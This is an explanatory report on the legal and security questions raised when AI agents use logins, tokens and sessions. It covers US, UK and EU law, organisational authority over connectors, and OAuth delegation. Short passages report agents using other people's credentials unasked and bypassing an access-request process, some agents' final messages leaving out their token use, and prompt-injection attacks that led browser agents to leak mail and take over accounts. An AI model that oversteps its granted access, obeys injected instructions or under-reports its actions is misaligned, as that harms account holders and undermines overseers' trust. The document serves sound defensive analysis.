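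The first step in this argument is weaker than it might appear, because Power Ventures also used software to reach Facebook, and nobody suggested that the software rather than the company was responsible. Perplexity's case differed because its product reached the website through the user's machine. According to Ropes & Gray, the *Power Ventures* court assumed without much analysis that Power accessed Facebook's computers, because the dispute there was about permission. The Ninth Circuit also compared Comet with a browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 California trial court case. That extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, and the trial court declined to treat this as access by the extension's maker. Comet's assistant was more active, but it also relied on the user's machine to contact the website.

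The distinction is clear but somewhat artificial. Perplexity's servers determine where the browser clicks, and they could presumably send the same instructions to a browser in Perplexity's own data centre. The customer would notice little difference, but Perplexity might then be the one accessing Amazon. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman warns that courts will have to look closely at what each supplier does for its users. At some undefined point, the supplier becomes the one legally responsible for the access.

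The court also relied on the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If an agent's visit counted as unlawful access, its user might be a criminal merely for using a browser with an assistant. The state law claim failed for similar reasons. McCarthy notes that the California Act is broader because it also covers a person who causes access, but the court considered the user to be the one who caused it. The court found that the other factors for an injunction also favoured Perplexity. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

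He limited the ruling to how Comet worked, as shown by the evidence before the court. The judges expressly did not create general rules for AI agents, and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law (the law of civil wrongs). They also did not overrule *Power Ventures*.

### The case after the appeal

On August 18, Amazon asked a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on September 10, and Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 21 that the complaint accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. This would be a serious problem for Perplexity if the disputed statement concerned contact between its servers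 and Amazon's, because the August ruling depended on there being none.

Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended case. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that a claim about what Perplexity's employees had done might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had trimmed the complaint but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding against Perplexity.

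No injunction from the original case now keeps Comet out of Amazon's store, and no court has finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law. The August ruling protects Perplexity only where the user's machine makes the requests. If the assistant works differently on Apple's mobile devices, a court could rule differently on the same shopping task.

### Breaking the terms without committing a crime

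A website can forbid agents in its terms of service, and a customer who uses one anyway may be in breach of contract. In the United States, that breach alone isn't hacking. The website can close her account or sue her, but a prosecutor would need to show more. The Ninth Circuit distinguished breach of contract from hacking in a footnote to the Amazon ruling, which leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms with users.

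Contract claims can still be expensive. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to treat scraping publicly available profiles as access without authorisation under the CFAA. According to Ropes & Gray, the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement through scraping and fake profiles, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. A service might also sue for trespass to chattels, meaning interference with someone's property, although in California it would have to show that the visits harmed or impaired its computers.

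In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, and told Muse's users that access by an unauthorised agent broke the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Constantin reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon also complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that the agent used credentials from secure storage without seeing them. If Muse contacts Amazon from Meta's own servers, Meta can't rely on the fact that protected Perplexity. But a service that can recognise an agent may find blocking it quicker than going to court.

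Goldman is uneasy about both outcomes. If the law enforces every website's restrictions, people could incur serious liability by visiting a site without studying its terms. If it doesn't, operators lose legal support for restrictions they have stated clearly and may need against hostile visitors.

### Permission in Britain, security measures in the EU

A person commits the basic offence in section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it is. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person is neither entitled to control access of that kind nor has consent from someone who is. Neither section requires the person to break a password or any other protection.

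In *Attorney General's Reference (No. 1 of 1991)*, a man visited a wholesaler where he used to work and, while the sales assistant was away from her terminal, entered a 70% discount for himself. The trial judge thought that section 1 applied only to someone who used one computer to get into another, but the Court of Appeal held that using the terminal directly was enough. In 1999, the House of Lords held that an American Express employee was authorised to see only the customer accounts that her employer's instructions covered, even though her login could open others.

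Article 3 of the EU's Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems covers a narrower offence. It requires member states to punish intentional access that is both "without right" and committed "by infringing a security measure", at least in cases that are not minor. Access is without right if the owner or another right holder of the system hasn't permitted it, unless national law allows it. The directive's introductory text adds that breaking a user policy or terms of service shouldn't lead to criminal liability if that is the only basis for the prosecution.

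This is a minimum, and member states can criminalise more. Still, the two approaches can give different results for session reuse. Suppose a colleague leaves his mailbox open on a shared office computer, and an employee has her agent search it, knowing that neither he nor their employer would allow it. Section 1 appears to cover her, because she knowingly uses a computer to get data without permission, as the man at the terminal did. Article 3 probably doesn't require a state to punish her, because the colleague had already logged in and the agent got past no protection. If the agent had broken into a locked mailbox, both provisions would cover the conduct.

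The law is less clear when an agent uses a token it finds in a file. In Britain, the question is still who consented to the token's use. Under Article 3 of the directive, one could argue that presenting another person's token infringes the login check, because the check exists to keep out everyone except that person. One could also argue that the check worked as intended, because it accepted a valid credential. The directive doesn't define a security measure, and the EU's Court of Justice appears not to have ruled on an agent that uses a found credential.

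### Who intended the access?

All of these offences require a guilty state of mind. The CFAA requires intentional access, section 1 requires intent and knowledge, and Article 3 covers only intentional acts. The requirement is easy to satisfy when a user tells an agent to log in with a colleague's token, knowing that she is not allowed to use it. She is then using the agent as a tool, as she would any other program.

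A harder and more common case is one where the user asks for a report, and the agent finds the token and decides to use it. ZwillGen, a law firm, reads the Amazon opinion to mean that an AI agent can't intentionally access a computer within the meaning of the CFAA. If the user never expected the agent to use the token, she doesn't have the necessary intent either. Anthropic reported that its model knew the GitHub token belonged to someone else, but that doesn't prove the user knew, and no established rule attributes a model's knowledge to its user.

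The user's legal position changes as she learns more. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge when someone believes that a fact is probably true and takes steps to avoid confirming it. Carelessness isn't enough, but a user who says "use whatever login works, and don't tell me whose it is" comes close to deliberate ignorance. In Britain, section 1 doesn't require her to have a particular program or file in mind, so a broad instruction could show intent to obtain access, but she must still know that the access is unauthorised. Once the agent reports that it is using a colleague's account, a user who tells it to continue will find it much harder to claim that she didn't know. Some users would never find out, because an agent's final message may not mention the token, as sometimes happened in Dhuri's tests.

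American law can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees do within their jobs and partly for its benefit, but normally only if an employee had the required state of mind. The EU directive also makes a company liable when a senior person's failure to supervise allowed someone under the company's authority to commit an offence for its benefit. Both rules assume that a human committed the offence, and it is undecided whether a court would extend them to a choice that only the software made.

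Developers are further from the individual act, but they can still be liable. Nosal didn't log in himself, and the *Power Ventures* court held Power's chief executive personally liable for a campaign he had directed. Staff who deliberately design an agent to get round a block after a service has objected look more like these defendants than staff whose model unexpectedly picks up a token do. That may be partly why Amazon's claim about Perplexity's employees interested the judge.

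Nobody had asked the models to use the four outside accounts in OpenAI's July 2026 test, but a prosecutor would still need to identify a person who intended the access or knowingly caused it. The account holders could bring a civil claim instead, for which negligence may be enough. They probably couldn't bring it under the CFAA, which excludes civil claims for negligent design of software. Under another law, such as state tort law, they would have to prove that OpenAI owed them a duty of care and that breaching it caused their loss.

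No court appears to have decided whether anyone is criminally liable when an agent is given an innocent instruction and chooses on its own to use a credential that nobody had permission to use.

### Three situations

| Situation | CFAA in the Ninth Circuit | Computer Misuse Act | Article 3 of the EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses its user's own session, and the service has no rule about agents | Probably lawful, because the user accesses her own account | Probably lawful, because the service consented to her access | Probably outside the offence, because the agent infringes no security measure |
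| The agent uses a colleague's token | Possibly unauthorised, even if the colleague agreed | Unauthorised unless someone entitled to control access consented | Depends on whether using a valid token infringes a security measure |
| The service has forbidden agents | Depends on which computer makes the requests and whom the service has told to stop | Depends on whether the service's consent covers access through an agent | A ban in the terms is not enough, but evading a technical block might be |

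In every cell, a criminal conviction also requires the relevant intent or knowledge.

The first situation is the safest, but some doubt remains when the account belongs to an employer. The service's consent to an employee's ordinary access doesn't show that her employer has agreed to let an agent use the account. In the United States, *Van Buren* would help her because the data was already open to her. The American Express decision would make it easier for a British prosecutor to argue that her employer's instructions had narrowed her permission.

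Under *Nosal*, when an agent uses a colleague's token, the system owner's permission matters at least as much as the colleague's. If the employer had expressly barred the user from that system, the colleague's consent would give her little defence. If she had equivalent access of her own and had forgotten to log in, a court might hesitate to call the agent's use of the token a computer crime, though it could still breach the employer's rules.

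The legal effect of a ban on agents depends on how the service communicates it. A sentence in the terms of use can support a contract claim, but under *Power Ventures* it doesn't establish a CFAA violation by itself. A letter to the agent's developer can withdraw that developer's permission, though after the Amazon ruling this matters only if the developer is the one accessing the site. Anyone who evades a technical block will find it harder to claim they misunderstood the ban. But the *Power Ventures* judges cautioned that getting round a blocked network address is not always unauthorised access, because the block may have another purpose.

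The law is least settled when the service notifies the user herself, as Amazon did with people shopping with Muse. She then knows that the service objects, and the Ninth Circuit treats her as the person accessing it. But the notice withdraws permission only for her agent and leaves her own account open. A court could compare the notice to Facebook's letter and treat her next visit with the agent as unauthorised. It could equally follow *Van Buren* and hold that she may enter her own account by any means, subject to a contract claim. The Ninth Circuit's concern about criminalising ordinary users favours the second reading, but the court was not considering a user who had received such a notice.

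## Who can permit an agent to act on an organisation's account?

An employee may be willing to let an agent use her work account, but her employer and sometimes people outside the company also have a say. Most organisations have one set of rules for staff logins and another for software the IT department installs. An agent in an employee's browser fits neither very well, because she chose it herself and it uses a login the company issued to a person.

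### Five parties and one mailbox

Suppose an account manager at an insurance broker wants help with her email. She pays for her own subscription to an AI assistant that can connect to her work mailbox. The mail provider shows her a consent screen, she approves access to read and send mail, and the assistant begins summarising her messages.

Her consent is technically valid because she was signed in to the right account, the provider's settings let ordinary users approve applications, and the assistant stays within the scopes shown on the consent screen. But the broker's written policy allows only AI tools that the company has reviewed, and nobody has reviewed this one, so she had no authority to approve it.

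Up to five parties may have a say in this one connection.

| Party | What it can decide | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | How to use her own access, within her employer's rules | Approved the connector |
| Administrator | Which applications may connect to company accounts | Left the choice to users |
| Data owner, the manager responsible for a set of records | Who may use the records, and for what | The head of claims, whom nobody asked |
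| Outside service | Whether automated tools may use it | The mail provider supports connectors |
| Customer | What the company may do with her records, by contract or by law | Sent medical reports to support a claim |

An administrator can often approve an application for the whole company at once. Ganglani (2026), in *Google Workspace AI Agent Permissions and Audit Trail*, distinguishes access that each user grants from domain-wide delegation, in which an administrator authorises an application to act for any user in the company. The application then doesn't need the employee's consent. But an administrator who can give an application access to every mailbox doesn't necessarily have the authority to share the medical reports in them. That decision probably belongs to the head of claims, who may have no access to the settings page.

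Customers rarely approve individual programs. Their main protections are the company's promises to them and data protection law. In the EU, a company that has another firm process personal data on its behalf needs a contract with that firm. The account manager accepted the assistant's consumer terms for herself, which probably doesn't create such a contract for the broker.

The open setting is weak evidence that the broker agreed to all this, because the broker's written policy contradicts that claim. It would be much stronger evidence at a company with no policy on AI tools, where an employee could reasonably think the decision was hers. Even then, the company could only have waived its own objection, and would still owe its customers whatever it had promised them.

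An administrator's approval can also be too broad to have the intended effect. *Account confusion risk in Claude connectors allows corporate data exfiltration*, by the security vendor Bold Security, describes how company data can reach personal accounts even though an administrator decides which connectors the organisation may use. Approval of a connector to a storage service covers the service rather than a specific account, and an employee may have both a work account and a personal account there.

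### Whose name is in the log?

When an agent acts as the employee, the service records her name. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that the person can't plausibly deny it. If the agent emails a customer's medical report to the wrong address, the log is evidence against an account manager who never saw the message. She could also send the report deliberately and blame the agent, because the log doesn't show which of them sent it.

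Companies sometimes try to solve this by giving the agent a shared administrator account, but that can hide who requested or approved a change. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a hypothetical employee, Emily, asks a company assistant for access to a dashboard. If the assistant grants it through an administrator account, the log records that account but not Emily's request or whether anyone approved it. The article also describes a real test of an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly within seconds.

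An organisation's administrators may not see all the evidence that an agent has been given access. Many companies route staff logins through an identity provider, a central service that checks who is signing in. In SC Media's *No more blind trust*, Aaron Parecki of Okta, which sells such a service, explains that the administrator's log shows a routine sign-in but not the next step, in which the application issues a token to the agent. Some applications let their own administrators see which agents hold tokens, but most don't. Okta sells a remedy for this gap, but the gap Parecki describes does follow from how OAuth works.

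Poor records make an incident harder to investigate, but a failure of separation of duties can cause one. Separation of duties means that no one person can complete a sensitive transaction alone. For example, one employee might enter a payment to a supplier and another approve it. Payment software usually enforces this rule by refusing an approval from the account that made the request.

An agent can satisfy that check and still defeat its purpose. Suppose a finance clerk looks after her manager's mailbox while he is on leave, and the payment system sends him approval links by email. She asks her agent to get an overdue invoice paid. It enters the payment from her account, finds the link in his mailbox and clicks it. The system records two accounts, as the rule requires, but one agent working for one person took both steps. The clerk could have committed the same fraud by hand, but with an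 agent it can happen without her knowing.

The Biometric Update article on Emily likewise concludes that any confirmation is worthless if the agent can click the approve button itself. For higher-risk requests, it recommends requiring something an agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login key stored on a device) or a biometric check. This shows that a person was present, but that person may still approve without reading closely, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done.

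Separation of duties also depends on two people thinking independently. If a clerk and her manager each let an agent handle payments, and both agents run on the same model, a forged invoice that gets past the first may well get past the second. Giving each agent its own account would not prevent this, and the log would show two apparently proper approvals.

### Access that outlasts the task

An agent may need access to a mailbox for ten minutes, but the grant the employee approved can last for months. NIST notes that companies often run short-lived agents without realising that the agents' credentials should be short-lived too. When the account manager cancels her subscription or changes jobs, she is unlikely to remember the connector, and the administrator may never have known about it.

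Material Security, which sells a product that monitors OAuth grants, reported in an article it contributed to The Hacker News that 80% of the security leaders it surveyed considered unmanaged grants a critical or significant risk. Yet 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor grants at scale, and another 33% relied on manual methods such as spreadsheets. The article doesn't give the number of respondents or explain how the company chose them, so the percentages are best read as a vendor's estimate. Still, it is easy to believe that many companies don't keep track of their grants, given how little the central logs show.

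Material also claims, too sweepingly, that grants don't expire when employees leave or passwords change. Google, for example, cancels refresh tokens that cover Gmail when the user changes her password, and disabling an employee's account normally stops applications that act through it. Grants are more likely to survive where the administrator can't disable the account, or where one employee's approval set up a connection for the whole company and nobody wants to break it.

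### Personal AI accounts with work data behind them

The broker's administrator controls the account manager's mailbox but not her account with the assistant. This matters if somebody breaks into the assistant.

In August 2026, Anthropic began signing users out of Claude because criminals had stolen their login sessions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (2026), the thieves used infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and cookies from an infected computer. With a copied session cookie, a thief can use an account without entering the password or any second factor. Anthropic also removed saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges. It had no reason to believe that the malware came from Claude.

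VentureBeat warned in an early September headline that stolen Claude cookies could reach corporate Gmail "through grants no IT admin can revoke". ClawBeat's *Stolen Claude session cookies can reach corporate Gmail* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the VentureBeat report, adds that the thieves targeted accounts that individuals had set up themselves and paid for by card, which a company's identity provider typically doesn't govern.

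A thief with the stolen cookie could open the employee's Claude account and ask Claude to search the connected mailbox. Claude would use the OAuth grant that the employee approved earlier, and the mail provider would receive a valid token from a familiar application. The thief would never encounter the company's login page. The stolen sessions made this possible, but the misuse that Infobae's *Cómo evitar que los hackers roben tu cuenta de IA* (2026) reports is thieves using up the victims' paid allowance.

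A company can often revoke these grants through the service that holds the data, so the claim that no administrator can revoke them is only partly right. Google lets administrators of company accounts block outside applications, and Ganglani includes these controls in his advice on limiting agents. An administrator who knows about a connection to a company mailbox can therefore usually cut it, but can't sign the employee out of a personal Claude account or delete what that account has already copied.

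Revoking access may still leave gaps. Buildkite, a service for testing and releasing software, recently gave its customers' administrators a button that cancels all existing OAuth access to their organisation. Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* lists what the button doesn't affect, including personal access tokens, browser sessions and any new grants that users approve afterwards. An employee whose agent stops working can therefore approve it again, and an agent working in her signed-in browser would keep its access.

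Infobae also reports figures from SOCRadar, another security vendor, which suggest that many work identities are linked to accounts of this kind. In 90 days of stolen-data records, SOCRadar found 1,500 work email addresses linked to AI accounts, at 482 companies. The records included sessions for ChatGPT or other OpenAI services at 358 of those companies. The reported explanation is that many employees sign up with a work address on a personal device, outside company policy. The figures count only people whose computers were infected, so they don't show how common the practice is. Some of the exposed accounts may also have been company subscriptions.

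A work address can make such an account look as though the company controls it. The company can close the mailbox when the employee leaves, but her conversations and any connectors to other services remain with the AI supplier until she or the supplier removes them.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

A breach in August 2025 showed what a lasting grant of access can expose. Drift, a sales tool owned by the software company Salesloft, connected to its client companies' Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records. Each company had approved the connection, and Drift held the refresh tokens.

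Attackers obtained those tokens and, according to Material's article, used them to enter the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations, including Cloudflare and PagerDuty. Salesforce had issued the tokens to Drift, so the attackers didn't have to get past any customer's login page or second factor. They then exported data in bulk and searched it for more credentials, such as passwords and keys for cloud services.

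The Drift case is relevant to agents because an assistant with connectors to mail, files and customer records holds the same kind of token for each of them. When an employee grants the assistant access, whether anyone else can use that access depends partly on how well the supplier guards its tokens. No AI agent chose to misuse anything in this case, and the tokens would have been just as useful to a thief if Drift had been an ordinary calendar tool.

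The attackers' search for further credentials made the damage harder to contain. People paste passwords and keys into support tickets and emails, so read-only access to those records can lead to accounts that the original grant didn't cover. Cancelling Drift's tokens stopped further access through Drift, but customers also had to find and replace any secrets in the exported records.

Material argues that a check at installation would have found nothing wrong, since Drift was a legitimate application until somebody stole its tokens. It concludes that companies need to monitor what connected applications do, and it sells a product for this. Monitoring could have caught a sudden bulk export, but the article doesn't mention cheaper measures. A company that had deleted its Drift connection when it stopped using the tool would have had no token to steal, and one that had granted narrower access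 would have lost less data.

### What current guidance asks for

NIST has been working on guidance for organisations since February, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on the subject. The draft called for systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to a particular user, and log the agent's actions under its own identity. NIST also asked for help with basic questions, such as how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The proposal covered only agents inside organisations, where there is more control over both the agent and the systems it uses.

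The August post is firmer. It calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" and recommends that organisations give agents their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of whoever operates them. Many companies that answered a separate NIST request for information wanted much the same. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those in favour of unique credentials for agents, limited authorisation and very fast revocation. Several of these companies sell identity products, which makes their agreement less persuasive.

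The newest guidance is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which set out principles for NIST on October 27, 2026. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved in higher-stakes actions. The agent's actions should be recorded in a log that it can't alter. More than 600 responses to the project's February paper helped shape the principles.

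OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* in December 2025. Identity and privilege abuse is third on the list, under the code ASI03. The entry covers agents that inherit more of a user's access than they need, carry credentials from one task to the next, or pass authority to other agents. It recommends limiting permissions by task and time and requiring fresh authorisation for sensitive steps, which is close to NIST's advice.

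For the insurance broker, following this advice would be fairly ordinary administration, starting with an inventory of the agents and connectors that can reach company accounts, including those that staff set up themselves. NIST warns that agents on employees' own machines make a central register hard to keep, so the broker would have to search its logs and also ask staff, who are more likely to answer if they don't expect to be punished for it.

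Each entry then needs a named owner. Tracing an agent to the person who launched it isn't quite enough, because that person may leave, and somebody still has to answer for an agent that runs every night. The owner should write down what the agent may do in terms a colleague could check. "Helps with email" is too vague, but a colleague could compare "Drafts replies in the sales mailbox, doesn't send them, and doesn't open claims attachments" with the agent's scopes and the log.

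Limits go out of date, so the owner should review them on a fixed date and whenever the agent gets a new tool. The broker also needs to know how to revoke access before it has to do so in a hurry. The Buildkite example is a good reason to test whether revocation also ends browser sessions and personal tokens.

None of this guidance binds private companies, and NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles. The web page for its project, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, shows that by mid-November 2026 the project had published a summary of the comments and was still inviting more. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) A full practice guide is still to come.

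### Ban, inherit or separate?

An organisation has to choose a policy before all the standards are ready. It could ban agents from signed-in sessions, let them inherit the user's access, or require them to have their own identities.

The case for a ban is that a single signed-in browser may give an agent access to email, cloud systems and source code all at once. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cites PleaseFix, a set of attacks disclosed by researchers at the Black Hat security conference in 2026 that worked on five browsers with built-in agents. In the attack on Claude's extension for Chrome, the user only asked for a summary of her inbox, but hidden instructions in an email caused the agent to leak her mail, share her Google Drive and take over accounts including her Slack. These were demonstrations, but a company that handles medical records might reasonably impose a ban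 without waiting for a real attack.

A ban rules out any work that agents can do only through web pages, which includes most tasks on older systems without an interface for programs. It is also hard to enforce, because a service often can't distinguish the agent from the employee. The greater danger is that people will work around it. An employee who can't use an agent in her work browser may forward documents to a personal account or, like the one in NordLayer's Confluence case, create a token to get past the obstacle. The company then has the same exposure as before and can see less of it. NIST remarks that consumers will keep sharing credentials unless the secure path is also the easy one, and there is no obvious reason why they would behave differently at work.

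Letting agents inherit the user's access is the easiest policy to adopt, and companies that do nothing have it by default. Staff can start immediately, and the agent can't open anything the employee couldn't open herself. Microsoft's version for connected applications is stricter. According to the security blog ad-cloud-sec, an application acting for a signed-in user gets only the access that both its granted scopes and the user's own privileges allow. For an ordinary employee, that may be her own mailbox and files. An administrator's privileges include his administrative roles, so the same connector with the same scopes can reach far more.

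Employees' existing permissions are seldom about right, because people accumulate access as they change roles. The excess does little harm in their hands because they have no reason to open most of it, but an agent that inherits it may try every folder when searching for an answer. Inheriting access through a browser session or a stored login also brings the attribution problems described above, so an arrangement that is easier to set up may create more work when something goes wrong.

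Separate identities fix the log, but they take more administration. Somebody has to create each account, decide its permissions, replace its credentials and eventually close it. If this takes three weeks, a team with a deadline will use an existing account. The survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite reports shared keys, which suggests that many teams do this.

Giving an agent a separate identity can also increase what employees can reach. Suppose the broker gives an agent its own account with access to all personnel files, so that it can answer managers' questions. A junior employee who isn't allowed to see salaries asks it what her colleague earns. If the personnel system checks only the agent's permissions, it will release the figure. The agent is then a confused deputy, properly identified but using its access for someone who lacks it. The system needs to identify both the agent and the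 person it is acting for, which is why NIST wants agents' credentials tied to their users.

No single policy suits every tool. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes a design that sets the agent's authority separately for each server that provides it with tools. For some queries, the agent uses a token that represents the employee and is valid for one query only. It uses its own identity for a data warehouse, and it can't send email, because another part of the system does that after somebody approves the message. This takes more thought than a general rule, but it puts the effort where a mistake would do serious harm.

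The broker could reasonably do something similar. It could let approved agents read an employee's calendar and ordinary mail with her access, as long as the records show that an agent was involved. Agents that run on a schedule or serve several people should have their own accounts, since no single employee is acting through them. Browser agents should stay out of payment approvals, administrator consoles and claims files until the company can enforce narrower limits there, either with protocols that identify both the employee and the agent or by other means. The broker would also need someone to answer requests for exceptions within a day or so, because the account manager with the full inbox already has a working subscription and may use it instead of waiting.

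## How can a system give an agent less access than its user?

An agent in its user's signed-in browser has all of her access, because the service identifies her only by her cookie, which the agent's requests also carry. She can tell the agent to use only part of that access, but the model may not follow the instruction. A firmer limit has to be enforced outside the model, by something that can recognise the agent's requests and refuse some of them. That could be the service, the server that issues tokens, a program between the agent and the service, or the browser.

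### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

An OAuth extension called token exchange lets a program swap one token for another that better suits its next request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes impersonation tokens, which identify only the user to the service, and delegation tokens, which also identify the agent.

If the company of the employee who wanted a regional sales figure gives its agents their own credentials, her agent could get a token for the customer database as follows.

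1. The agent sends the authorisation server a token that represents the employee and another that represents the agent. It also states which service it wants to reach and with which scopes.
2. The server validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for this employee. Her token can include a field, `may_act`, that names the party allowed to do so.
3. If the server approves, it issues a new token for the database, which can name them both.

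In simplified form, the new token might contain this:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://customers.example.com",
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "sales-assistant" },
  "scope": "reports.read",
  "exp": 1796137200
}
```

The `sub` (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and the `act` (actor) field identifies the agent. The other fields specify which service should accept the token, what the token allows, and when it expires (here, 3 p.m. UTC on December 1, 2026).

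The database can now record that the sales assistant opened the report for the employee. It can also apply rules to the agent that it doesn't apply to her, such as a ban on exporting the customer list. A payment system could reject any approval that arrives through an agent, which would have stopped the finance clerk's agent from approving its own invoice. If the assistant malfunctions, an administrator can block it without disabling her login. Without the `act` field, the database would have only an ordinary token for the employee.

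Naming the agent doesn't reduce its access, however. A token could identify the agent and still let it do everything the employee can. The token above is narrow because of its scope and expiry time, and Jones and colleagues note that a server can also limit impersonation by scope or time, or to a single use.

When an agent requests several scopes at several services, the request covers every scope at every service. An agent that asks for read and write access to both the calendar and the payroll system is therefore asking for permission to change payroll records, even if it only meant to add a meeting. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this. These tokens can also be very short-lived, and one of the standard's examples lasts a minute.

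Support for the `act` field is patchy. The standard lets the authorisation server decide whether to issue a token that names both parties, and if the agent sends no token of its own, the result can only be impersonation. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token, or to classify what sort of actor it is. It proposes one, but it is an individual draft, and its April version expired on November 1. Until services agree on something like it, a company may issue a token naming both the user and the agent to a service that reads only the user's name.

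### Forty permissions, twelve and three

An agent's effective access should be whatever the user may do, the agent may do and the task needs, all at once. If U is the set of the user's permissions, P the set that company policy allows the agent, and T the set that the task requires, the agent should have

E = U ∩ P ∩ T,

which means that an operation has to appear in all three sets.

Suppose the employee has 40 permissions across her company's systems. The policy for agents allows 12 of them, mostly for reading and drafting. Her request needs three: searching for reports, opening the regional one, and posting in the team's channel. If the policy allows all three, the agent gets only those three.

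| Limits applied | Permissions | Possible pairs of permissions |
|---|---|---|
| The user's access only | 40 | 780 |
| The user's access and the agent policy | 12 | 66 |
| The user's access, the agent policy and the task | 3 | 3 |

The last column matters because an agent can do harm by combining two permissions that are harmless separately, such as permission to read confidential documents and permission to email people outside the company. A security team can review three pairs, and perhaps 66, but hardly 780.

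The rule gives the agent only the permissions that appear in all three sets, which can be fewer than the smallest set contains. If the policy forbids agents to post, the three sets share only two permissions, so the agent can find the figure but has to give it to the employee to post. When the same agent works for a junior colleague who holds only five of the 12 permissions, it can use at most those five. The rule would have protected the salaries in the personnel example, where the system checked the agent's permissions but not those of the person asking.

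How much access to allow is less clear when an agent works for several people at once, for instance by answering questions in a team channel. A cautious system would allow only what everyone in the channel may see, but then adding one contractor with limited access could make the agent nearly useless to the rest. South reports that no popular protocol supports this kind of shared agent.

The count of permissions is also a poor measure of danger, since one of the three might be permission to delete a database.

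T is the hardest of the three sets to establish. A company already keeps records of what its staff may do, and an administrator can write the agent policy once, but somebody or something has to work out what each new task needs. In Muruaga's design, the person who starts the session declares its purpose, the resources and actions it may involve, and anything off limits. The model can't change this declaration, but people may tire of writing one for every task.

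Zhou and Zhang describe two ways to automate the choice of permissions. A system called MiniScope selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan, which saves effort but presumably gives more access to an agent that plans to do more. El Helou and colleagues match the request to the available scopes by meaning. Cryptography can prevent anyone who later receives the token from widening those scopes, but it can't correct scopes that were badly chosen.

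Ibrahim and Li (2026) think in *Overlaying Governance* that listing every permitted operation is infeasible, because agents come up with actions nobody anticipated. Instead, they would limit which resources an agent can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. They would also check every action, when the agent requests it, against both the agent's identity and the authority its user has delegated.

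The timing matters because the contents of a token are fixed once a server has issued it. If the employee changes department at noon, a token issued at 11.55 may still contain her old permissions, whereas a fresh check would use the new ones. A fresh check could also take account of circumstances, as in Ibrahim and Li's example of an employee who lets an agent read her mailbox only inside the company's network. An action has to satisfy both their rules and the company's existing ones. They support the design with proofs and measure how long the checks take on large synthetic models of an organisation, but this doesn't show whether agents can get their work done under such limits.

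### Passing the work to another agent

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents. Token exchange can record this by placing one `act` field inside another. Suppose the sales assistant, with its 12 permissions, asks a search agent to find the report:

```json
{
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "scope": "all twelve permissions",
  "act": {
    "sub": "search-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "sales-assistant" }
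  }
}
```

The outer `act` field identifies the agent now making requests, and the inner one identifies the agent that passed it the work. An investigator could use this record to trace a mistake. But the search agent still has all 12 permissions, because adding a name to the chain doesn't change the scope.

The database can't make up for this by examining the chain. Jones and colleagues require a service to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information, so the database can't use distrust of an earlier agent as a reason to refuse a request. The authorisation server therefore has to reduce the scope each time it issues a token for the next agent.

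Muruaga sets out a rule that gives each agent only the permissions that the previous agent had and its own role also allows. If the search agent's role allows ten permissions, and the assistant has four of those among its 12, the search agent gets four. Suppose it then hands the report to a formatting agent whose role allows six permissions, including only one of those four. The formatting agent gets that one. If the system kept a record but didn't narrow permissions, the formatting agent could have had all 12.

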